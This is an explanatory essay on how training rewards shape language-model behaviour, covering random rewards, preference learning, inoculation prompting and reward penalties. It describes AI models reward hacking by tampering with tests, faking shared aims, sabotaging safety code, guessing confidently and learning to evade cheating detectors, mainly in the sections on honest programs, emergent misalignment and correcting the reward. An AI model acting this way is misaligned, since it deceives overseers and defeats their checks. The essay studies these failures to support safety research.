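Reachability is defined using an average, so the best run among many does not estimate it. Finding the best run also requires someone to mark every trained model's answers, which brings back the information that random rewards leave out. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among eight runs can add at most three bits of information about the right answers, but even one bit can be enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one. A developer who trains 32 models on coin-toss rewards and keeps the best still relies on an accurate measure of quality, but uses it to select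 a model instead of to set the rewards.

Random rewards can also undo what a model has learned. Of 96 random-reward runs, 35 reached at least 50% accuracy at some check during training, but only 15 of those were still at that level at the end. In a separate experiment, the model received correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. One run reached 90.5% and finished at 3.0%. Random rewards are as likely to punish a good answer as to reward it, so, unlike correct rewards, they don't consistently reinforce good answers.

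### Preferring a poor answer to a worse one

A developer can also train a model on pairs of poor answers, with the better one in each pair labelled. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They began with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on example answers. For each prompt, they paired an answer from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred.

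The trained model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 tests that included mathematics and general knowledge. Tülu 3 was trained from the same starting model, but its preference data relied on much stronger models such as GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues also found that preference training on weak answers could improve a model even when training it to imitate those answers made it worse.

The difference comes from how the two methods use an answer. Imitation moves the parameters in the direction

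∇ log π(y_better | x)

which makes everything in the better answer more probable, including its mistakes. Direct preference optimisation, a common method of training on pairs, moves them in proportion to

∇ log π(y_better | x) − ∇ log π(y_worse | x)

This makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. If the two answers begin with the same words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly. The contributions of similar later passages may partly cancel.

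The divisor question shows why this helps. Both 9 and 6 came from adding at the end instead of multiplying, but only 9 came from first adding one to each exponent, which is correct. Training a model to imitate 9 teaches it that step but also the mistake of adding at the end. Training it to prefer 9 to 6 mainly teaches the correct step, because both answers share the mistake. If the model already tends to multiply, it can then combine the two steps and get the correct answer, 24.

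Geng and colleagues hypothesize that the gap in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough for a model to learn from even when both answers are poor. They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, in which the gap between two weak teachers gives a stronger student a useful signal. The proof does not guarantee the same result for a language model. The answers may also differ in ways unrelated to quality. If the larger model's answers are usually longer as well as better, the student may learn to write longer answers.

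The labels can be wrong for individual pairs too, since Geng and colleagues used model size as a stand-in for quality. Training can still work when some labels are wrong, as it can when a verifier makes random errors.

Learning from weak pairs therefore conflicts with the absolute version of the quality standard, because it reinforces poor answers. It conflicts much less with the ordinal version, because the labels rank most pairs correctly even though both answers are poor.

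Random rewards satisfy neither version of the requirement. They can bring out an ability that a model already has, but they don't make that ability the goal of training, and further training may remove it. If a coin flip decides each reward, swapping heads and tails doesn't change what the model learns on average. Swapping the labels on every pair of poor answers, however, would train the model to prefer the worse answer.

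## Accurate rewards that teach unwanted behaviour

Accurate rewards can still teach unwanted behaviour, even though training on mostly accurate labels for pairs of poor answers has succeeded. Researchers have made a model cheat more often by training it only on answers they had correctly judged to be honest. Accurate grading can also favour guessing over admitting ignorance, and it can leave a learner with a goal its designer never intended.

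### Honest programs that taught a model to cheat

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave short programming problems to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each problem's test cases included one that was wrong. For a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, for example, the wrong test listed 20 as the correct output for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails that test. A program can pass every test only by cheating, which here means including a special case that returns the test's wrong answer.

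The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this instruction it cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, used a language model to identify the cheats, and kept only honest answers. They also checked many of these by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
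3. They deleted the instruction to cheat and trained the model on the honest answers as replies to the neutral request that remained.

The researchers then tested the model on new problems of the same kind, and it cheated significantly more than before training. As a control, they trained another copy on the same honest answers but left the instruction in place, and that copy cheated less. They also repeated both versions of the training using only answers that cheated.

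| Training answers | Instruction to cheat during training | Cheating by GPT-4o-mini afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Kept | Less than before |
| All honest | Removed | More than before |
| All cheating | Kept | Slightly more than with honest answers and no instruction |
| All cheating | Removed | The most |

A model trained on cheating answers with the instruction in place may learn mainly to cheat when told to, so it is a weak benchmark for unprompted cheating. The similarity between the two middle rows is therefore less alarming than it looks. The important comparison is between the first two rows, which have the same answers and labels but opposite results.

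Training only on the honest answers is a form of rejection sampling, so it meets even the absolute version of the quality standard. Training normally reinforces an answer as a reply to the prompt that produced it. Here, the model produced each answer y under an instruction to cheat, but the update raised log π(y | x), the log-probability of giving y in reply to a neutral request x. Training therefore made the model's ordinary replies more like the honest replies it gives when told to cheat.

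The model's reasoning in those replies was unusual. It wrote out its thoughts before writing its program, and it mentioned a test case in 50% of these reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32% and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it planned to return the first of three numbers in certain cases to satisfy the tests, then wrote a correct program for finding the largest. Most traces were less suspicious. When the researchers picked ten at random, they considered seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

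### How cheating can rise when every example is honest

A small calculation shows how such examples could increase cheating. Let r be the share of responses in which a model plans to pass the tests, a the chance that it cheats after making such a plan, and b the chance that it cheats otherwise. Its overall rate of cheating is

c = r·a + (1 − r)·b

As an invented example, suppose a model plans to pass the tests in 10% of its responses, and cheats in 40% of those responses and 2% of the rest. It cheats 5.8% of the time overall. Suppose training then raises the share of responses with such a plan to 32%, the share in the training data, and lowers the two cheating rates to 30% and 1%. The model is now less likely to cheat whichever way it reasons, but it cheats 10.3% of the time overall because it plans to pass the tests much more often.

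If the model had started with r at 60%, the same training would have cut its cheating from 24.8% to 10.3%. This may explain what happened when Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the instruction. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less. All of them still cheated more than copies trained on the same answers with the instruction.

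The experiment with other models also tested a rival explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't seem to express it. The researchers expected subliminal learning to disappear when the two models had different origins. The increase persisted in those cases, so the visible reasoning probably matters. But the increase was largest for GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may also contribute.

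A model that imitated these training examples perfectly would never cheat, because none of them cheats. The increase in cheating therefore depends on the model learning the reasoning more readily than the honest endings, and longer training might reverse it. The evidence comes from one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, in which the model chose between an honest program and a cheating one. Azarbal and colleagues say that switching prompts in this way is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Their result shows that behaviour can get worse even when the labels on final answers are accurate, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

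### Whether the labels were accurate

One objection is that the labels were perfect only for the programs, while each response also included reasoning. A strict grader would mark down a response that planned to satisfy an incorrect test, even if the final program didn't follow that plan. On this view, many flawed responses in the training data were labelled as good, and anyone who held that rewards must track output quality would have expected the unwanted behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues partly agree, since they conclude that developers may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes.

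The objection is strongest for the 32% of traces that stated an intention to pass the tests. It is weaker for the 20% that pointed out a wrong test, because a careful programmer should notice such a mistake. One trace recognised that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 is 0, considered a workaround for the faulty test and decided to write the correct logic first. Some markers would praise this as an honest response to temptation, while others would mark it down for considering the workaround at all. The harsher verdict is easier to reach now that we know such traces led to more cheating.

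In the control, training on the same responses with the instruction left in place made the model cheat less. No score for the response alone, including its reasoning, could have predicted both results, but a score for the response as a reply to a particular prompt could have. A programmer told to pass the tests by any means will naturally discuss the tests, and writing an honest program anyway is admirable. If nobody has mentioned cheating, a plan to satisfy an incorrect test is a bad sign. The objection therefore succeeds if the judge assesses each response against the prompt used in training, which here was not the prompt that produced the response.

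This revision is reasonable and testable. If the reasoning causes the rise in cheating, removing the traces that state an intention to pass the tests should reduce the rise, and training on the programs alone should remove most of it. If cheating still rose after training on the programs alone, the cause would be something a reader could not see in the reasoning.

Turner takes the result as support for his view that a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. The result more directly supports the narrower claim that training on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more common. This is unsurprising, because the reasoning was part of the text that the model learned to produce. Training might not also strengthen the unwritten computation behind an answer, since a different computation might be the easiest way to make the same words more probable.

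### Right-or-wrong grading and the value of a guess

Right-or-wrong grading can encourage bad habits even when no prompt is changed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such grading helps to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

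Suppose that a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

on average, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003, which is still more than an honest admission of ignorance.

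The grader in this example makes no mistakes about correctness. Its fault is that it gives a confident falsehood and an admission of ignorance the same score, although the falsehood can mislead someone. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors that depends on a stated confidence threshold t. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Guessing then pays only if

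p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The table shows the expected reward for a guess that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
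| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A grader can rank the three kinds of answer correctly and still encourage guessing. If it gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −0.1 for a wrong answer, it would satisfy the ordinal version of the quality standard, but a model would gain from guessing whenever it had more than a 9% chance of being right. The penalty has to reflect how bad an error is compared with no answer, which depends on what the model is used for. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical to work out for every question and user. They would instead state the confidence threshold in each question so that a model could adjust to it, as some national exams tell students about penalties for wrong answers.

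Their formal argument is about tests of finished models. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". This gives developers who want high scores a reason to produce models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, and adds that a reward model that scores confident, detailed answers above accurate ones will push a policy toward elaborate fabrications. That second problem comes from an inaccurate reward, but the incentive to guess remains even when the grader is never wrong.

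The same incentive appears if a developer uses right-or-wrong scores as training rewards. Suppose four attempts at a question are a lucky right guess, two wrong guesses and "I don't know". GRPO gives the right guess an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other three −0.58, so training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong guess. With t at 0.75, the rewards are 1 for the right guess, −3 for each wrong guess and 0 for "I don't know", and the advantages become +1.26, −0.98 and +0.70. The lucky guess still gets the most credit, but the three guesses average −0.23, so the update favours abstaining overall.

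This correction fails if the model never abstains. A group with one right guess and three wrong ones gets rewards of 1, −3, −3 and −3 with the penalty, and 1, 0, 0 and 0 without it. GRPO turns both sets of rewards into the same advantages. The penalty can affect training only if "I don't know" appears among the sampled answers, so a developer may first have to teach the model to say it.

Kalai and colleagues have shown that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of any model's behaviour it explains. They also argue that many false statements originate before reinforcement learning, when a model learns to predict text that includes facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. They note that training on human or AI feedback has reduced some kinds of falsehood, including common misconceptions, so the incentive to guess doesn't always prevail.

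### The coin at the end of the level

An older experiment with game-playing agents is a harder case, because more careful grading could not have improved the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

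The agents became good at reaching the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They could still avoid the obstacles, but they used that skill to go right instead of to get the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

The reward was exactly what the designers wanted, and it never made a mistake. Let R be a reward for getting the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, every run that earned one would also have earned the other, so

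R(τ) = R′(τ) for every training run τ

A designer who cared only about reaching the end could have used R′ and produced the same updates, as in Turner's example where the goal is the only red object present. The agent therefore learned to pursue whichever of the two was easier for the network to learn.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about shape or colour, which the training reward did not distinguish.

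Changing the training levels helped, even though the reward stayed the same. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents were far more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the test. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different learning algorithm, which practised on levels with coins in other places but received no rewards on those levels. The same accurate reward can therefore lead to different goals, depending on the situations and algorithm used in training.

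Saying that the agent learned to go right slightly simplifies the result. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often in the test than an agent unable to see it would have. These were also small networks in a simple game, and a modern language model might well learn a different goal when two goals fit its training. But a larger network would also receive the same updates from R and R′, so the reward would not determine which goal it learned.

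### Reasoning, honesty and motive as parts of quality

A defender of the quality standard can say that these rewards were inaccurate because each measured only part of a response's quality. On this view, a good response has sound reasoning, honest confidence and the right motive as well as a correct result, and an accurate reward must account for all of them. This defence works only if someone can assess those extra qualities, and so judge the reward, without first seeing how the trained model behaves. Otherwise, calling a reward inaccurate only means that the training went badly.

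Written reasoning passes this test reasonably well. A judge can read it beside the training prompt and object to a plan to satisfy a false test, whatever the model does later. But scoring the reasoning can train the model to disguise it. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading written reasoning during reinforcement learning, because models might learn to write misleading reasoning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* restated this policy after automated graders had seen models' reasoning in some training runs. A developer who follows it must deliberately leave part of a response's quality out of the reward so that people can still learn from the reasoning.

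Honesty about uncertainty can also be assessed in advance, though not from one answer, because a model that knows a date and one that guesses it correctly both write "30 September". But a grader could ask the question several times. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays were evidence that it was guessing, and Kalai and colleagues cite methods that detect falsehoods from such inconsistencies. Such a grader judges the model's pattern of answers, so it could reasonably give the same correct answer a high score from one model and a low score from another. This makes the quality standard more useful, but it departs from the original idea that a reward measures the individual output being graded.

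The defence does not cover the CoinRun agent's motive, which a grader cannot yet assess directly. While the coin is always at the end, an agent whose goal is to reach the coin can make the same moves on every level as an agent whose goal is to go right. Researchers could tell them apart by moving the coin, but they would then be looking at behaviour in new situations, which is the effect standard's test of a reward. If some method could reliably identify an agent's goal from its network, a grader could assess its motive directly and the defence would apply.

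Without such a method, including motive in quality makes a reward's accuracy depend on other levels and what the agent learns from them. Suppose the agent reaches the coin at the end of an ordinary training level and earns 10. If every other level also has its coin at the end, the agent may learn to go right, and the defender would have to call the 10 inaccurate. If 2% of the other levels have their coins elsewhere, the agent may learn to pursue the coin, and the same 10 for the same moves would be accurate. "Accurate" would therefore no longer describe how well the reward measured the run.

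By the effect standard, the second training run was better, as intuition suggests, but a developer would see this only by testing the agent with the coin moved. Tests solely on levels like those in training would have shown nothing wrong with either run.

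## Rewarding flawed outputs under prompts that ask for them

The prompt paired with a rewarded answer can affect whether a model learns honesty or cheating. Azarbal and colleagues made a model cheat more by training it on honest programs written under a prompt that encouraged cheating, after replacing that prompt with a neutral one. Inoculation prompting does the reverse, training a model on answers with an unwanted trait under a prompt that asks for the trait. Developers then leave the request out when people use the model. The model tends to show the trait less than if it had been trained on the same answers under ordinary prompts.

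### One wrong program under two prompts

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a request for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number. The request includes one test, which requires the function to return 2 for 10. The training answer, a function that always returns 2, passes the test but is wrong for 15, whose smallest prime divisor is 3.

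Ordinary training reinforces this answer y as a reply to the plain request x. For inoculation, the researchers add a sentence saying that the code should pass the given test and fail on anything else. If x′ is the longer prompt, the updates follow these directions:

Without inoculation: ∇ log π(y | x)

With inoculation: ∇ log π(y | x′)

Ordinary training and inoculated training use the same answer and give it the same weight. On a new problem without the added sentence, the ordinarily trained model copies the test's expected output into its code, while the inoculated model writes a function that works in general.

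These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of example answers. This method has no separate reward, but every example in effect gets a weight of 1 in the update rule. Wichers and colleagues tried the approach in four settings.

| Model | Unwanted trait in the training answers | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Programs that pass only the given test | More correct programs and less cheating |
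| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreement with the user's answer to a maths problem | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse maths |
| Qwen2-7B | Harassment in persuasive replies | Less harassment with four of five prompts |

In the first setting, the model was trained only on programs that cheated, but with two of the four inoculation prompts it solved more problems after training than before. Wichers and colleagues think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those programs.

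The prompt's wording can matter a great deal. In the maths setting, changing "Behave" to "Respond" at the start of one prompt made it much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports less success in this setting. With maths problems redesigned to prevent shortcuts, the paper found that inoculation rarely led models to reject a user's false claim and give the right answer.

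In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed that the method can separate two traits that always occur together in the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model that it always spoke Spanish, it later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

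### Why asking for a trait can limit learning

Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. A toy calculation shows how this could work. Let p be the probability that a model cheats, and suppose that

log(p / (1 − p)) = s + c

The model's general tendency to cheat is s, and the effect of the developer's addition to the training prompt is c. Reinforcing a cheating answer raises both in proportion to 1 − p, so the update is small when p, the model's probability of cheating, is already high. Suppose s starts at −4 and training continues until the model cheats on 95% of training prompts.

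| Addition to the training prompt | Starting value of c | Cheating in training, before and after | Later cheating without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.8%, then 95% | 95% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 0 | 1.8%, then 95% | 37% |
| A request to cheat | 6 | 88%, then 95% | 2.9% |

Going from 1.8% to 95% requires s + c to rise by 6.9. If the developer adds nothing to the prompt, all of that rise carries over to ordinary use. If the developer adds an irrelevant sentence, s and c each rise by half that amount, and the rise in c disappears when the sentence is removed. If the developer adds a request to cheat, s + c needs to rise by only 0.9, so s hardly changes.

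The middle row corresponds to a criticism of the early results. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Riché and Warncke found that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, including traits the developer wants. Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may therefore come from using different prompts in training and testing, whatever the training prompt asks for.

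The content of the request also matters. In the coding experiments by Wichers and colleagues, four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well than requests to cheat. Tan and colleagues found no protection from a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention the unwanted behaviour. They also taught a Qwen model to write in capitals when its prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when it was named Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations could inoculate the model only after it had learned them.

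The toy calculation also predicts that prompts which elicit more of a trait before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation and inoculation in four cases. Their main coding experiment doesn't fit this prediction, because some prompts inoculated very well even though none had made Qwen2-7B cheat before training. The model may have learned to follow the request early in training, which would have raised c, but the researchers did not test this.

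### When rewarded cheating spreads

Training a model on a narrow fault, such as cheating on tests, can change how it behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control from that work in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Training on the same programs then did not cause wider misbehaviour in the original tests.

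One explanation is that an answer is evidence about the kind of assistant that would write it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code 90% of the time, and a helpful one does so by mistake 1% of the time. An insecure program then raises the probability of malice to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or 48%. If a teacher has asked for insecure code and both kinds of assistant supply it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%. Training on insecure code therefore favours a malicious character much more strongly when nobody asked for the code.

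In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a similar spread from reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained Claude models in programming environments from Anthropic's production training, where a model could earn reward by tampering with the tests instead of solving the task. In unrelated settings, models that had learned to cheat pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code used in safety work, according to a summary in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

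Riché and colleagues report that this wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90% when the training prompt permitted the cheating. The reward still favoured cheating, so this result concerns only how far the misbehaviour spread. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not examine whether the models still cheated on programming tasks after the permission was removed, or whether inoculation made them worse programmers. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training.

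Tan and colleagues got a similar result with fine-tuning. They used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unusual artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A training prompt that called the model malicious and evil almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour for all three, although the models still learned the narrow trait. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%, and that prompts eliciting the trait protected against emergent misalignment better than placebo prompts did.

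Cheating generalises more in some models than in others. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained on some exploits used new ones significantly more often only when explicitly asked to cheat. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised from one exploit to another much more readily.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

A model can pass ordinary tests after inoculation and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the ones in training, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They retested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the questions were framed as educational, like the training prompts. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, at 0.3%.

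GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under an inoculation prompt that calls the model malicious and evil later misbehaved under several harmless system prompts. Those system prompts did not make the original model misbehave. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in the format of those examples. With no system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time, but the inoculated models nearly always did so when given the training prompt.

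The toy calculation allows for this, because c also rises during training. A language model has no separate parameter for each exact prompt, so another prompt with similar wording can activate part of what the model learned, even if that prompt means something quite different.

Training a model on its own answers seems to reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With the prompt still present, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time when trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% when trained on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Both findings are relevant to Anthropic's training, which probably uses the model's own answers and includes reasoning.

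Other common remedies also leave conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found it in models trained on a mix of harmless examples and insecure code, and a small amount remained in GPT-4o after later training on 10,000 harmless examples. They still think these methods can be worthwhile, because the methods often reduce misbehaviour even when the cues that trigger it are present.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used a small set of clean examples to weaken the dependence on the prompt. They attached the inoculation prompt only to examples that might contain the unwanted trait, and gave the clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts. The clean examples were 5% of the data, but were repeated to make up 25% of training. On average across six setups, models trained this way showed less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, and kept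 more of the wanted trait, than models trained with standard inoculation.

This method depends on identifying the clean examples accurately. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put flawed answers among them, the unwanted trait appeared much more often. Mistakenly inoculating clean answers did little harm. In an extension, they tied the remaining misbehaviour to a secret token, which a provider could delete from users' requests before the model received them. The model showed much less of the trait when the token was wrong or missing than when it was correct.

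Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns from the flawed answers. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. Because the first adapter already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it.

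In three setups where inoculation prompting had created new triggers, the researchers found none with the simplest kind of adapter. Adapters also work for traits that a prompt can't elicit, such as writing in a cipher the model has not yet learned. But the simplest adapters preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, and versions that preserved more of it left more triggers. Across nine setups, the results were too uncertain to show how large the overall improvement was.

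### Changing the prompt in reinforcement learning

Inoculation is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training answers. Telling it to cheat while it writes them may make it explore cheating more. Wichers and colleagues propose generating the answer under the plain prompt and adding the instruction to cheat only for the update. Azarbal and colleagues study this approach under the name recontextualization.

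| Prompt when the model answers | Prompt in the update | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Asks for cheating | Asks for cheating | Inoculation prompting |
| Plain | Asks for cheating | Recontextualization |
| Asks for cheating | Plain | The switch that made GPT-4o-mini cheat more |

Recontextualization changes what the update does on average, which becomes

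E[Z · ∇ log π(y | x′)], with y drawn from π(· | x)

The answers are sampled from one distribution but the gradient is computed under another, so the usual argument that the average update raises expected reward no longer applies. Training on mismatched answers may also leave stronger triggers for misalignment. In two models, Dubiński and colleagues found that conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable under the model itself.

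A prompt can also describe the grader instead of asking for bad behaviour. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether a user had added two numbers correctly, often rewarding it for agreeing with wrong answers. They stated in each training prompt how easily the grader could be misled. The test prompts described a grader that could not be misled, and the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. In three of the nine runs, training did not overcome the model's initial tendency to agree.

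*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that penalises the model for changing how it predicts the words of the prompt, but leaves its answers free to change. The prompt and the reward stay the same. This method kept cheating below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

### Correcting the reward instead

The alternative is to find the cheating answers and stop rewarding them. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared this with inoculation. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose prompt named the function that would run the tests. The model could cheat by replacing that function with its own. The model tried this in 0.09% of answers before training, but every run without an intervention learned to cheat, typically within 80 to 100 steps.

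Wong and colleagues tested two ways of using a detector. A penalty lowers the reward for any flagged answer by the amount a correct answer earns. Screening removes flagged answers from the update. The detectors included a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a language model acting as a judge.

| Intervention | Detector | Result over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% of answers cheat |
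| Penalty | Perfect | About 0% |
| Screening | Perfect | 0.9% |
| Penalty | 90% accurate, with artificial errors | 15% on average, with one run learning to cheat |
| Penalty | Probe, 80% accurate | 0% |
| Screening | Probe | One run learned to cheat |
| Screening | Language model, about 50% accurate | Two runs learned to cheat |
| Inoculation prompt | None needed | Varies from little cheating to almost constant cheating |

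With a perfect detector, penalties and screening both produced models that programmed better than models trained without the loophole. The most protective inoculation prompt described the loophole explicitly, and it also reduced programming ability the most. A developer who knows a loophole well enough to describe it could often close it instead.

Penalties worked better than screening because they make cheating less likely, while screening only avoids reinforcing it. Under screening, the model kept earning rewards for correct programs that also replaced the test function, and this behaviour spread. Penalties did more harm than screening when mistakenly applied to answers that didn't cheat, so at the same detector accuracy they reduced programming ability slightly more.

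A penalty discourages cheating only if it makes cheating less rewarding than the model's average answer. Suppose a cheating answer earns 1 if it escapes detection and 0 otherwise, and the detector catches 90% of such answers, so cheating earns 0.1 on average. If the problems are so hard that the model's average reward is 0.05, cheating still has a positive advantage and becomes more common. Wong and colleagues saw a failure of this kind.

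A model can also learn to evade the detector. In the runs that ended in cheating, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one run, the answers became unusually long, and the language-model judge was worse at spotting cheating in long answers. Inoculation avoids this problem because it uses no detector.

Khalifa and colleagues made a similar comparison using arithmetic puzzles, with a model that could either solve each puzzle or edit the files that defined and checked it. Inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the prompt no longer asked for it, a better result than Wong and colleagues found. But the model's ability to solve puzzles fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas it kept improving when training used penalties instead.

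Their penalties were only partial. A correct solution received a reward of 1, a detected cheat received between 0.25 and 0.75, and a failed attempt received 0. Cheating was therefore rewarded more than honest failure, which would violate a strict version of the quality standard, but solving the puzzle was still rewarded most.

Correcting the data even earlier gave the best results. The model was first trained on another model's solutions, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues removed those examples before reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other intervention.

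### Whether the rewarded answer was good after all

A defender of the quality standard can argue that inoculation does not reward flawed outputs. If a prompt asks for code that only passes one test, code that does only that is a good answer. The same idea helped to explain how GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from training on honest programs.

This defence fits the coding example fairly well, though not perfectly. The prompt asks for code that fails on all inputs other than those tested, but the function that returns 2 is correct for every even number. The defence fits the experiment on artistic tastes much less well. There, a prompt calling the model malicious and evil prevented nearly all the wider misbehaviour, even though it didn't ask the model to like out-of-tune recorder solos.

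A researcher who worked on the project by Wichers and colleagues also doubts that fitting the instructions is what matters. In the discussion of the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, this researcher writes that the original theory was about matching the instructions to the rewarded behaviour, but now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training answers do, so that training does not strengthen a cheating character. On this account, an answer can fall well short of what the prompt asks for and still be useful for training.

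Adapters are even harder to explain with this defence. The prompt asks for nothing unusual, so a flawed answer is as bad a reply as it would be in ordinary training. The model learns less of the flaw from it only because the adapter, a temporary set of weights, already supplies the flaw. Someone who judged only the answer and its prompt, however accurately, could not predict this difference.

Even where the defence fits, it also has a problem, because a developer can make almost any answer good by writing a prompt that asks for it. Nobody in the coding example wanted a program that works for only one number, and the researchers chose that request for its expected effect on later behaviour. If quality means doing what the prompt asks, a developer can use the quality standard to justify the reward, but not to decide which prompt to train under.

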